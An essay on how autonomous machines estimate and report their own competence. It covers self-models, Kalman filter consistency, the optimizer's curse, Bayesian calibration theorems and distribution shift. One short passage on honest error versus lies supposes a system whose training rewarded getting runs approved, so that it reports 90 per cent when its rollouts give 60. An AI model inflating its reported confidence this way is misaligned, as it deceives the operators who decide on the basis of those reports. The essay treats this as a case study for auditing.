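# Confident self-assessment from a wrong self-model, and the trust operators misplace in it

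## How a machine assesses its own competence, and who relies on the result

Some autonomous machines estimate how likely they are to succeed at a task and report the estimate to the person in charge. That person usually cannot inspect the software and has to decide whether to let the machine go ahead. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driverless truck that carries doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the doughnuts if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give the truck's software the gang's approximate location. Before a run, the software reports to a dispatch supervisor that the truck will probably get through, and the supervisor approves or cancels the run.

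That message is a competence report, which tells a person how likely the machine is to do a given task to a given standard. The supervisor is the operator, the person who decides whether to give the machine a task, let it continue or take over. The standard has to come from outside the machine. A truck that delivers doughnuts two hours late has succeeded if the standard is only that they arrive, but not if they have to arrive on time.

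### From a world model to a probability

The software cannot rehearse the run on the real roads, so it rehearses in a world model, the machine's internal description of how its surroundings change and respond to its actions. A common mathematical form for such a model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, here every combination of truck position and gang position;
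- a set of actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back, stay;
- a transition model, P(next state | present state, action), which gives the probability of each possible next state;
- a reward for each step, here −100 while the truck is still on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it and +1,000 if it reaches the goal.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A solver is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

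Once it has a policy, the software can simulate the run. It places the truck and the gang at their current positions, looks up the policy's action, draws the next state at random from the transition model, and repeats until the truck arrives or the gang catches it. Each simulated run is called a rollout. If *n* of *N* rollouts meet the standard, *n*/*N* estimates the probability of success, and with 10,000 rollouts the standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point. Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts on one road map. The distribution of total rewards had two peaks, one for deliveries and one for captures, and the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of the rollouts.

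A success rate does not show how good or bad the outcomes are. The researchers therefore set a lowest acceptable total reward, *z*\*, and compute two averages over all rollouts: *U*, the amount by which the reward exceeds *z*\* (counting shortfalls as zero), and *L*, the amount by which it falls short (counting excesses as zero). Their indicator is (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*), which ranges from −1 to +1. Suppose a plan yields +25 or −5 with equal probability and *z*\* is 0. The success rate is 50 per cent, but *U* is 12.5 and *L* is 2.5, so the indicator is about 0.67. Where only success or failure counts, a simpler variant equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of success. The indicator was −1 on a map where the gang could cut off every route, and much higher on a map with several escape routes.

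A machine's self-confidence is a number it computes to estimate its own competence at a task. The competence report gives the operator that estimate as a phrase or a percentage.

Many newer robots use a neural network instead of an explicit table of transition probabilities. The network generates the camera images that would follow each action, and the policy reacts to them as if they came from a camera. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use such rollouts to score policies before deployment, since physical trials are slow (2,500 trials of one policy took 100 hours of human work). A person or another AI model watches each generated video and judges whether the task succeeded. The resulting success rate is the same kind of quantity as the truck's, and a robot could report it in the same way.

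These predicted rates can closely track real ones. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 50 simulated runs per policy with 20 real ones and found a correlation of 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 real sessions. But a correlation shows only that better policies get better scores. If a world model added ten points to every success rate, the correlation would still be perfect, but an operator who read those rates as probabilities would overestimate every policy's chance of success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar upward shift in the world models it used for comparison, whose rollouts showed failed grasps as completed ones. The line fitted to their predictions gives a policy that never succeeds a success rate of about 9 per cent. The improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional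 physics simulation rather than a real robot.

### The part of the model that describes the machine

A machine's self-model is the part of its model that describes the machine's own body, state, sensors and abilities. One parameter in the truck's self-model is the probability that it moves to the intersection it steered for. In two of the experiments by Israelsen and colleagues, that probability is 0.7, and the rest of the time the truck ends up at some other neighbouring intersection. If the real truck steers worse than that, every rollout simulates better steering than the truck has.

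Roboticists often use "self-model" more narrowly. In *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a self-model represents a robot's physical shape and structure, and the robot can update it without human help as its body changes. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) had a real six-joint arm learn the geometry of its joints from images, joint readings and a few measured hand positions. Half of the learned model's predictions of the hand's position were within 6.4 mm of the true position. For the arm's nominal model, even after calibration, the equivalent figure was 11.7 mm. Even a calibrated model of a machine's own body can therefore be a centimetre out, which matters for picking up a screw but hardly for a box.

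A self-model also covers only what its builders put into it. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) learned the shape of its body well enough to plan reaching movements and copy human poses. It needed external support while copying them, because its self-model included geometry but not physics and could not have predicted a fall. *iAm.md* (2026) puts the self-model into a text document, which an AI agent combines with a map of the surroundings to judge what the robot can do. With the document, the agent completed its task in 50 minutes, and 4 of 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the agent did not finish within its 110-minute limit, and all 19 grasp attempts failed.

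### Estimating position, and the error in the estimate

Every rollout starts from the truck's current position, which the software also has to estimate. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a system's state and how far off that estimate may be. This error estimate is also a self-assessment, though a narrower one than a forecast of success.

The filter alternates between two steps. In the first, it uses a model of motion to move the old estimate forward (ten metres per second for one second puts the truck ten metres on) and increases the stated uncertainty, since real motion never matches the model exactly. In the second, it compares a sensor reading with the reading it predicted and shifts its estimate by a fraction *K* of the difference, which is called the innovation. In one dimension, *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and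 *R* the variance of the sensor noise. If both have a standard deviation of 3 metres, *K* is one half, the estimate moves halfway towards the reading, and the stated standard deviation drops to about 2.1 metres. That last figure doesn't depend on the reading, because the standard filter calculates its stated uncertainty entirely from the noise levels and motion model that the designer assumed.

*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) explains that if those assumptions hold, the filter's errors average zero and their actual spread equals the spread the filter reports. Engineers call such a filter consistent. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which estimates the motion of a robot in contact with its surroundings, tests for consistency by dividing the squared error by the variance the filter reported. Values that are too high indicate that the filter is overconfident.

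*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) measures overconfidence in a filter that tracks a simulated drone by radio from outside the drone. The test statistic should have averaged 4 but averaged 23.29, so the filter's stated variance was about six times too small. No setting of the assumed sensor noise fixed this, because the filter could not represent the correlation between axes or the occasional very large bearing errors. The same filter appeared underconfident when judged only by its innovations, the differences between predicted and actual measurements.

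### Five factors of self-confidence

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, compare a robot's self-confidence to a Kalman filter's estimates of its own errors. People can trust those estimates if the filter is correctly tuned, and they could trust the robot's self-confidence if it truly reflects how well the software fits the task. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, breaks self-confidence into five factors. Alignment with user intent is whether the machine turned the operator's wishes into the right goals. Model and data validity is whether its model represents the real world well enough. Solver quality is whether the planning algorithm's shortcuts suit the task. Expected outcome assessment is whether the plan's likely results meet the standard, measured on a scale from −1 to +1. Historical performance is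 what earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest. Israelsen and colleagues computed only outcome assessment and solver quality, and discussed possible methods for the other three. They computed both factors as if the model described the task perfectly, although both depend on its accuracy.

Solver quality measures how well the truck's planner performs against a trusted reference planner that can use more computing power. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that searched 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the reference, and planners that searched one to three steps did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the reference searched 25 steps ahead, and the only shallower planner that performed about as well searched 22. A planner can therefore be adequate for one delivery and inadequate for the next without any change to its code. An earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence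 for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), compares solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A good athlete may correctly expect to lose, and a poor, naive athlete may misjudge how the game will end.

### Trust and reliance

A machine's actual competence is how often it would meet the standard in the situation it faces. Israelsen and colleagues contrast this with perceived competence, which is what the machine computes about itself. The operator sees only the perceived competence and has to act on it.

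Israelsen and Ahmed, in the survey *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (2019), define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly becomes dependent on another party after considering that party's characteristics, including competence. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as approving a machine's run or looking away while it happens. They recommend that designers aim to influence reliance, because trust is hard to measure and people's behaviour can differ from the trust they feel. In one experiment they cite, feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust, but their use of the system did not change to match. Misplaced trust is therefore best defined by behaviour, as reliance on a machine in a situation where its actual competence does not warrant it.

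Operators act on competence reports. Israelsen and colleagues summarise a study in which 255 online participants each approved or cancelled a series of simulated doughnut deliveries by truck. The researchers paid for successful deliveries, penalised captures heavily and penalised cancellations lightly. People who saw reports on both outcome assessment and solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and said they trusted the truck slightly more. This is good evidence that competence reports are useful when the underlying model is sound, as the researchers assumed it was.

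Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, gave non-experts various kinds of information before showing them videos of robot arms doing kitchen chores. The robot's estimate of its own success rate was useful to 79 per cent of participants, and the higher the rate, the more comfortable they were with having the robot do the task at home. One participant treated anything below 70 per cent as "iffy". The estimate was also the only kind of information that significantly improved participants' predictions, which were then right 61.9 per cent of the time. The estimates were accurate because the researchers presented real test results as the robot's own forecasts. Even so, when participants were most confident of success, the average estimate they saw was only about 76 per cent.

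### Honest error, lies and unfinished plans

Suppose fuel prices rise and the gang stops chasing trucks and instead waits in ambush at spots that are hard to escape. Israelsen and colleagues give this as an example of something the designers may not know and the truck's model leaves out. In the rollouts, the gang still gives chase. If 90 per cent of those rollouts end in delivery, the software reports a 90 per cent chance of delivery, even if the truck gets through only 60 per cent of the time on real roads.

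The report is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the stated events occur. One measure that reflects this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. In this situation, reporting 90 per cent scores 0.33, while reporting 60 per cent would score 0.24. Yet the report is honest in a narrow sense, because it passes on exactly what the software computed. It would be a lie if the rollouts gave 60 per cent and the screen showed 90, perhaps because training had rewarded the software for getting runs approved. An auditor with access to the rollouts could detect the lie by comparing the two numbers. That comparison would not reveal the honest error, because the numbers would agree. Only real deliveries or some test of the model against the world could reveal it.

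A poor plan in a good model is a separate fault. Israelsen and colleagues used the easy map, which had several escape routes, but stopped the solver before it converged on a policy. Every rollout then ended with a negative total reward, and the indicator fell to −1. That was a correct forecast for that plan, but an operator who saw only that figure might conclude that the roads were impassable and cancel the delivery, when the solver only needed more time. The researchers therefore want operators to receive the outcome and solver-quality figures together.

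## Confidence computed inside a model and confidence in that model

The figures for outcome and solver quality both describe how the truck would do if its model were accurate. The supervisor who approves a run needs to know how likely the truck is to do well on the real roads, whether or not the model is accurate, and that probability can be very different.

Let *S* be the event that the delivery meets the standard. Let *V* be the event that the model is valid, which means accurate enough, in the present situation, for the conclusions the software draws from it. The rollouts estimate P(*S* | *V*), the probability of success given that the model is valid. The supervisor needs P(*S*). The two are linked by the law of total probability:

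P(*S*) = P(*S* | *V*) × P(*V*) + P(*S* | not *V*) × (1 − P(*V*))

Suppose the software reports 0.95, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is invalid, and the truck gets through 30 per cent of the time when the model is invalid. Then P(*S*) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.885. The chance of losing the doughnuts is 11.5 per cent, more than double the 5 per cent implied by the software's figure. About 61 per cent of the losses would come on days when the model is invalid, and a better planner would not prevent those. Even a plan that never failed in the rollouts would have only a 93 per cent chance of success.

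The formula simplifies by treating the model as either valid or invalid. Every model is a little wrong, and a small error in the truck's steering probability may lower the result by only a point or two. A fuller version would have one term for each way the model might be wrong, weighted by its probability. The simple version still shows that the supervisor needs two numbers besides the reported 0.95.

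### Why more rollouts do not help

With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error of a success rate of 0.95 is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.002. A million rollouts would reduce it to 0.0002. But each rollout draws its events from the model's own transition probabilities, so the average approaches the success rate that the model implies. If the gang has switched to ambushes and the truck now gets through 40 per cent of the time, the report is off by 0.55, about 250 times the standard error. More rollouts would not correct this. They may even do harm, because a supervisor who reads "95.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.2" could easily mistake the precision of the simulation for the precision of the forecast.

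Computing power is more useful for varying the model's assumptions. In one experiment, Israelsen and colleagues varied the probability that the truck reaches the intersection it steered for, from 0 to 1, and predicted how well a trusted planner would do at each value. The planner did best as steering became perfectly reliable, and its results became much more erratic once the probability fell below 0.9. An engineer can conclude that the steering probability needs careful measurement, but can't learn from this experiment how well the real truck steers. The method also tests only quantities already in the model, so it can't show how the truck would fare if the gang lay in ambush, which the model leaves out.

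### The optimizer's curse

More planning can make a planner's reported confidence less accurate. A planner uses the model to rate many plans and picks the highest-rated one. Every rating contains some error, and a plan may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. The chosen plan's rating is therefore too high on average, even if the model is as likely to underrate any given plan as to overrate it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

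Suppose ten plans would each succeed 80 per cent of the time on the real roads, and the model's rating of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the software would report 87.7 per cent on average for the highest-rated plan. That is nearly eight points too high, even though no single rating is biased. The overstatement grows with the number of plans. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two for thirty.

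The effect is weaker when one plan really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values lie further and further apart. Gaps and overstatements are both in standard deviations of the rating error:

| Gap between true values | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
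| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper put the overstatement at 0.22 for a gap of one and 0.05 for a gap of two. Those figures came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler thank a consultant, Tim Nieman, for pointing out the error.

The choice itself may be sound, but as *The optimizer's curse* stresses, the estimate of its value is the problem. If all ten plans are equally good, the truck loses nothing by taking the one with the highest rating. But the supervisor is deciding whether to send the truck at all, and that decision depends on the inflated rating.

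Unreliable estimates can also lead to a worse choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each but have unreliable labels that range from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. A truck's planner can make the same mistake by choosing a poorly modeled back road over a well-modeled main road.

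A policy involves many such choices, since it assigns each state the action that looks best. The statistician who wrote *The optimizer's curse* studied a similar structure in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. In their decision trees, chance determines the situation, and the decision-maker then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Averaging the estimates for the chosen options over all situations overstates the value of the whole tree.

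Part of the curse is easy to remove. If the planner rated each plan from only 100 rollouts, some of the winning plan's lead would be luck in the simulation, and a fresh batch of rollouts for that plan would remove it. Fresh rollouts can't remove the part that comes from the model's errors, because they repeat the same errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse, which is to treat each rating as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior estimate by Bayes' rule before choosing. In the simplest case, this moves each plan's rating towards the average success rate. If true success rates average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, a plan rated at 90 per cent should count as 85. A Kalman filter uses the same arithmetic to move its estimate only part of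 the way towards a noisy reading.

One reader of the post found it unclear which prior to use. A competence report needs an equally awkward input, the size of the model's errors. An engineer can measure this by comparing ratings with real deliveries, but not by running more simulated rollouts.

### How the five factors depend on each other

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own scores. The five factors of self-confidence are not independent, and the dependence runs one way. A forecast of the outcome can be trusted only if the planner found a good policy, but the planner's quality does not depend on whether the forecast is favourable. Both scores also depend on the validity of the model. The truck's software could therefore give excellent marks for outcome and solver quality while the gang waits in ambush, and both would be worthless.

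The researchers see some protection in this ordering. An operator who saw a low score for model validity alongside a high score for outcome would have reason to doubt the high one. They suggest giving the operator all five scores, or a summary equal to the lowest of the five, so that a good forecast can't hide a doubtful model. They also see protection in having people outside the machine set the standard for success, because the software then can't lower it. But they call this protection limited, since the data behind the scores still come largely from the agent's own version of the task. They also have not yet computed a model-validity score for the truck, so the most important warning in the scheme is missing.

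They compare the danger to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little competence at something to overestimate their ability. The psychologist David Dunning's explanation is that people need the same knowledge to do well in a subject and to notice that they are doing badly. The truck's software is in a similar position, because it uses one model both to plan the run and to judge the plan. The comparison is imperfect because the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns poor performers, while a truck with an outstanding planner and years of successful deliveries could be just as overconfident on the day the gang changed its tactics.

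### Scoring reports against real deliveries

The remedy that Israelsen and colleagues propose is to compare the reports with what actually happens. They cite a programme on competency-aware machine learning at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which asked its research teams for ways to validate a machine's self-assessments. The metrics included:

- coverage: whether the assessment captures everything that influences competence;
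- correctness: whether the effect of each influence is known;
- fidelity: whether the assessment predicts the level of competence accurately;
- reliability: whether the machine keeps to the level it stated.

Leaving an ambush out of the model is a failure of coverage, but it would probably show up as a failure of fidelity, when deliveries went wrong more often than the reports had predicted.

For fidelity, the researchers recommend the Brier score, on which lower is better. If the software states a probability *q* and the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

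(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects the uncertainty of the task, which no forecaster can remove. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for a wrong report, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. A truck that reports 0.95 but gets through 40 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.54. If it reported 0.5 every day, it would score 0.25.

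A truck can score well and still perform badly. If the gang caught it every time and its software always reported a zero chance of success, it would get a perfect score of 0. The score can also mislead when the outcomes are simulated. Israelsen and colleagues mention studies that scored reports against "actual or simulated" performance. If the truck's own model supplied the simulated outcomes, a report of 0.95 would score about 0.05, which looks excellent, whatever was happening on the real roads. A separate and more accurate simulator would make a better test, but the score's value would then depend on how accurate that simulator was.

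A few real deliveries can discredit a report that 10,000 rollouts supported. If the true success rate were 0.95, the chance of three or more captures in five runs would be about one in 900. A smaller error takes longer to find, and distinguishing 0.95 from 0.885 with any assurance would take roughly a hundred deliveries. A machine that does a dangerous job only once will never build up such a record.

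### What a coherent forecaster must believe

The software might track its own results and lower its confidence after a run of failures. Whether it can do so without breaking the rules of probability is an old question in statistics, which Dawid (1982) posed for weather forecasters in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. The paper's forecaster is coherent, meaning their probabilities obey the laws of probability and so never lead them to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The forecaster is also a Bayesian, who starts with probabilities for every possible course of the weather and updates them each day.

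Each evening, a coherent Bayesian forecaster states the probability of rain for the next day. A critic then picks a set of days to examine, using any rule that relies only on information available the evening before, such as every day, every Monday, or every day with a forecast near 30 per cent. The critic compares the average forecast on those days with the proportion of them on which it rained. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the two figures converging as the set of days grows without limit, and so must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

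The proof uses the difference between the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, this difference has an expected value of zero each day, whatever happened before. The differences therefore behave like winnings in a fair game, and their average shrinks towards zero. If the forecaster's probabilities are wrong, the real differences need not average zero, but the forecaster uses those same probabilities to judge how likely they are to be wrong.

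In Dawid's example, a forecaster names a temperature each evening and gives the next day an even chance of being warmer or cooler, and 80 per cent of days turn out warmer. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but a coherent forecaster has to attribute the record to chance, like a long run of heads from a fair coin. A truck that tested its reports against its own rollouts would have a similar problem, because its simulated deliveries would succeed as often as it predicted.

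According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of every earlier event always expects to be calibrated. A coherent forecaster without that feedback expects it only under a further condition.

Sometimes the certainty is justified. If the forecaster considers a family of possible models, rules none of them out, and the truth is among them, the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated. But a forecaster whose models leave out the truth is just as certain, and may pass a simple test. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that each day's weather is independent of the last and forecasts the proportion of rainy days so far (strictly, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* rainy days out of *n*). If rainy days come in spells, these forecasts will still match the overall frequency of rain, but they will be wrong on days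 that follow a rainy day. The truck's reports could have the same hidden fault if ambushes came in streaks.

Dawid regarded the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Miscalibration is common, so it seems irrational to give it probability zero. The sensible response to a bad record is to recalibrate, for example by saying 40 per cent wherever one used to say 95. But a coherent forecaster has already taken the record into account in each forecast, and adjusting the forecast again because of it would be incoherent. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) also reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on this kind of recalibration.

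In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Kadane had defended coherence, arguing that it requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane also asked which finite record should persuade forecasters that they had become miscalibrated, since a finite record never settles what happens in the long run.

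Dawid writes that the dilemma is harmless if the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system tentatively, and they can change or discard it when its predictions don't match what happens, because their own judgement doesn't come from its probabilities. The truck's software fits this description as long as someone outside it keeps the records and has the authority to withdraw it.

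### Belot's criticism and the replies

Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some set of starting probabilities could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. For any forecaster, Oakes constructs a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50 per cent or less, the real chance is 50 points higher, and if the forecast is above 50 per cent, the real chance is 100 per cent minus the forecast. When the forecast is 95 per cent, it therefore rains only 5 per cent of the time. Such a world is contrived for weather, but less so for a truck that a gang is targeting. A gang that overheard the reports could act only on days when the software was confident and the supervisor was sure to send the doughnuts.

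Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that such failures are in one sense typical. In the proof, two players write an endless record of snowy and snowless days, taking turns to add as many days as they like. One player tries to spoil the forecasts by making it snow whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise. By adding enough days at each turn, that player can repeatedly push the average error on the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days to at least 25 percentage points, whatever the opponent does. Topologists regard a set of records as negligibly small if a player can always keep the record out of it in this way. The records on which a given forecaster is calibrated form such a set, yet a Bayesian forecaster is certain that the real record will belong to it.

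In a companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot extends the complaint to learning in general ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). A Bayesian estimating a coin's bias from endless tosses is justifiably certain of success. But Bayesians are just as certain they will succeed when they try to work out, digit by digit, whether an endless binary number is rational, even though open-minded Bayesians typically fail at this. Belot concludes that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance.

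It is debatable how much this notion of "typical" should worry anyone. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1. Yet the records in which it does so are also negligible in Belot's sense, because a player could always add enough heads to move the proportion away from one half. So the result gives no reason to expect that forecasts will fail in any particular town, and Belot sees no special problem for practical statisticians. The comparison between the coin and the binary number supports a stronger point. A Bayesian is as certain of success on a nearly hopeless problem as on an easy one, so an onlooker cannot use that certainty to tell which kind of problem the Bayesian is facing.

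Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian can doubt, without inconsistency, that their opinions will ever converge to the truth. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears when the number of observations is arbitrarily large but finite.

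Both replies help the philosophical theory more than they help a supervisor, because the practical danger lies in finite records. A truck makes only finitely many deliveries, and a coherent forecaster is still almost certain that its forecasts will be well calibrated over them. Over 100 forecasts with feedback, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) implies that the forecaster assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to a gap of 20 percentage points or more between its average forecast and the observed frequency, whether its model is excellent or terrible.

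### Reserving probability for a wrong model

An obvious response is to have the software reserve some probability, say 10 per cent, for its model being wrong. This helps because the software can then learn from failure. Suppose the truck from the start of this section has a 10 per cent chance of an invalid model and a 30 per cent success rate in that case. Its first report is 0.885. If the gang catches the truck on that run, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an invalid model from 10 to 61 per cent, and the next report drops to 0.55. After another capture, the probability is 96 per cent and the report is 0.33. Software that had reserved nothing would still report 0.95 after twenty captures in a row. Statisticians call the underlying principle Cromwell's rule, which says that nothing that could happen should be given probability zero.

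The learning works only because the doubt came with a prediction of 30 per cent. If the engineers have a specific alternative in mind, such as a gang that lies in ambush, they can simulate it and get a figure. But then they have built a larger model, which can also be wrong, and Oakes's result rules out a model large enough to be calibrated in every possible world. If the doubt stands for "something we haven't thought of", they have nothing to simulate. The success rate could then be anything from 0 to 1, so they can say only that the overall probability lies between 0.855 and 0.955.

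The software could compute the 10 per cent itself, but it would need a model of how its models fail, and the supervisor would then have to ask how far to trust that model. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected similarly that the Bayesian correction seemed only to produce a new batch of estimates with the same problem.

Records from outside the truck are a better source. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a machine could draw on the experience of other machines, and that this history could override scores that depend more heavily on the model. If a company had sent trucks to 200 new towns and the model had proved invalid in 20 of them, 10 per cent would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it will be invalid in the next town. That estimate would be too low if fuel prices rose everywhere at once, because every truck runs the same software and the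 model would fail in all the towns together. A supervisor who has read about the fuel prices should raise the estimate, and is better placed to do so than the software or the engineers who wrote it.

Even a well-chosen reserve does not identify the days when the model is wrong. Suppose the software reports 0.885 every day, the model is valid on 90 per cent of days, and the success rates are as before. The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 88.5 per cent of deliveries succeed. But on ambush days the truck gets through only 30 per cent of the time, so a supervisor who relies on the 0.885 to approve the run is misplacing trust.

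One reason to report the two probabilities separately is that a single figure of 0.885 could come from a sound model of a risky road or a doubtful model of a safe one. If the road is risky, the supervisor can only accept the risk or cancel. If the model is doubtful, it may be worth sending someone to look for motorcycles before the truck leaves. If that check revealed every ambush and the supervisor cancelled those runs, the success rate of the approved runs would rise from 88.5 to 95 per cent, with no change to the truck or its planner.

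## Three ways a model of the world or of oneself can be wrong

The 10 per cent chance of an invalid model, used in the examples so far, could cover three faults. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was built or trained on and those where it is now used. The truck's model may be accurate in the flat, dry town where engineers collected the data but inaccurate in a hilly, snowy one. Unmodelled dynamics are causes of change that the model leaves out. If it leaves out wind, its forecasts are wrong on windy days in both towns. A wrong self-model misdescribes the machine, for example its steering, sensors or remaining fuel. If the model assumes sound steering and the truck's steering is faulty, the error is present in every town, but a second truck with the same software and sound steering does not have it.

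The remedies differ too. Fresh data from the hilly town would correct a model trained only on flat roads, but not a model that cannot represent wind. Fresh data on one truck's worn steering would not help the next truck. A single event can still cause more than one fault. When the gang stops chasing trucks and lies in ambush, the roads no longer behave as they did in the training data, and the model also does not include the cause of the change.

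### Distribution shift

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. Rudner and Toner point out that good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ meaningfully from the training data.

Snow is a change in the inputs. The probability of meeting situation *x* and getting outcome *y* is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*), and a shift can alter either factor. Suppose the truck's software correctly estimates that a delivery has a 95 per cent chance of success on a dry day and a 70 per cent chance on a wet day. In a town where it rains one day in ten, 92.5 per cent of deliveries succeed. Where it rains six days in ten, only 80 per cent do, but the estimate for each day is still right because only P(*x*) has changed. If the training data contain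 no snowy days, however, the software's estimate for a snowy day is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong.

A change in P(*y* | *x*) is more dangerous because nothing in the inputs reveals it. On the day the gang switches to ambushes, the weather and the positions of truck and gang may be exactly the same as on a day when 95 per cent was correct. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes an early robot that compared its surroundings with places it had already seen and asked a person for help if they looked unfamiliar. That method works when a robot leaves a corridor and enters a laboratory, but it would not detect that the task had become harder in a corridor that still looked familiar.

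Researchers can measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy as the inputs change. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image-recognition networks on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, each at five levels of severity. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Earlier studies had found that networks were overconfident, and became more so as inputs departed from the training data. The three older networks behaved that way. The three newer ones started out underconfident, and their calibration error fell as the images got worse, even though they made more mistakes.

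Shift lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence. In the newer networks, this offset their existing underconfidence; they had not become better at judging bad images. Suppose a network is right 86 per cent of the time and its average confidence is 77 per cent. If blur lowers its accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by 12, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. In a network that is right 80 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 84 per cent, the same blur would widen the gap from 4 points to 12.

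This would also explain why recalibration backfired. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a network's stated probabilities, cut the calibration error of one newer network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean images. But the researchers had fitted the corrections on clean images, and for another newer network, EVA, temperature scaling increased the error by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. Correcting underconfidence on clean images also removes the margin that would have offset overconfidence on corrupted ones.

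The favourable pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions. Calibration error rose with the error rate in all four, including the newer ones. They attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar images. A robot in an unusual workplace is unlikely to have had such training.

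Averages also hide individual failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines networks that classify satellite images, and measures how far corruption moves each image in a network's internal representation. Networks whose confidence hardly responded to this movement tended to have a larger share of images that had moved a long way and that they still classified wrongly with high confidence (correlation 0.80). A buyer could not have used accuracy to identify the well-calibrated networks. Cutting the training data from 75 per cent to 1 per cent left the accuracy ranking fairly stable but scrambled the calibration ranking.

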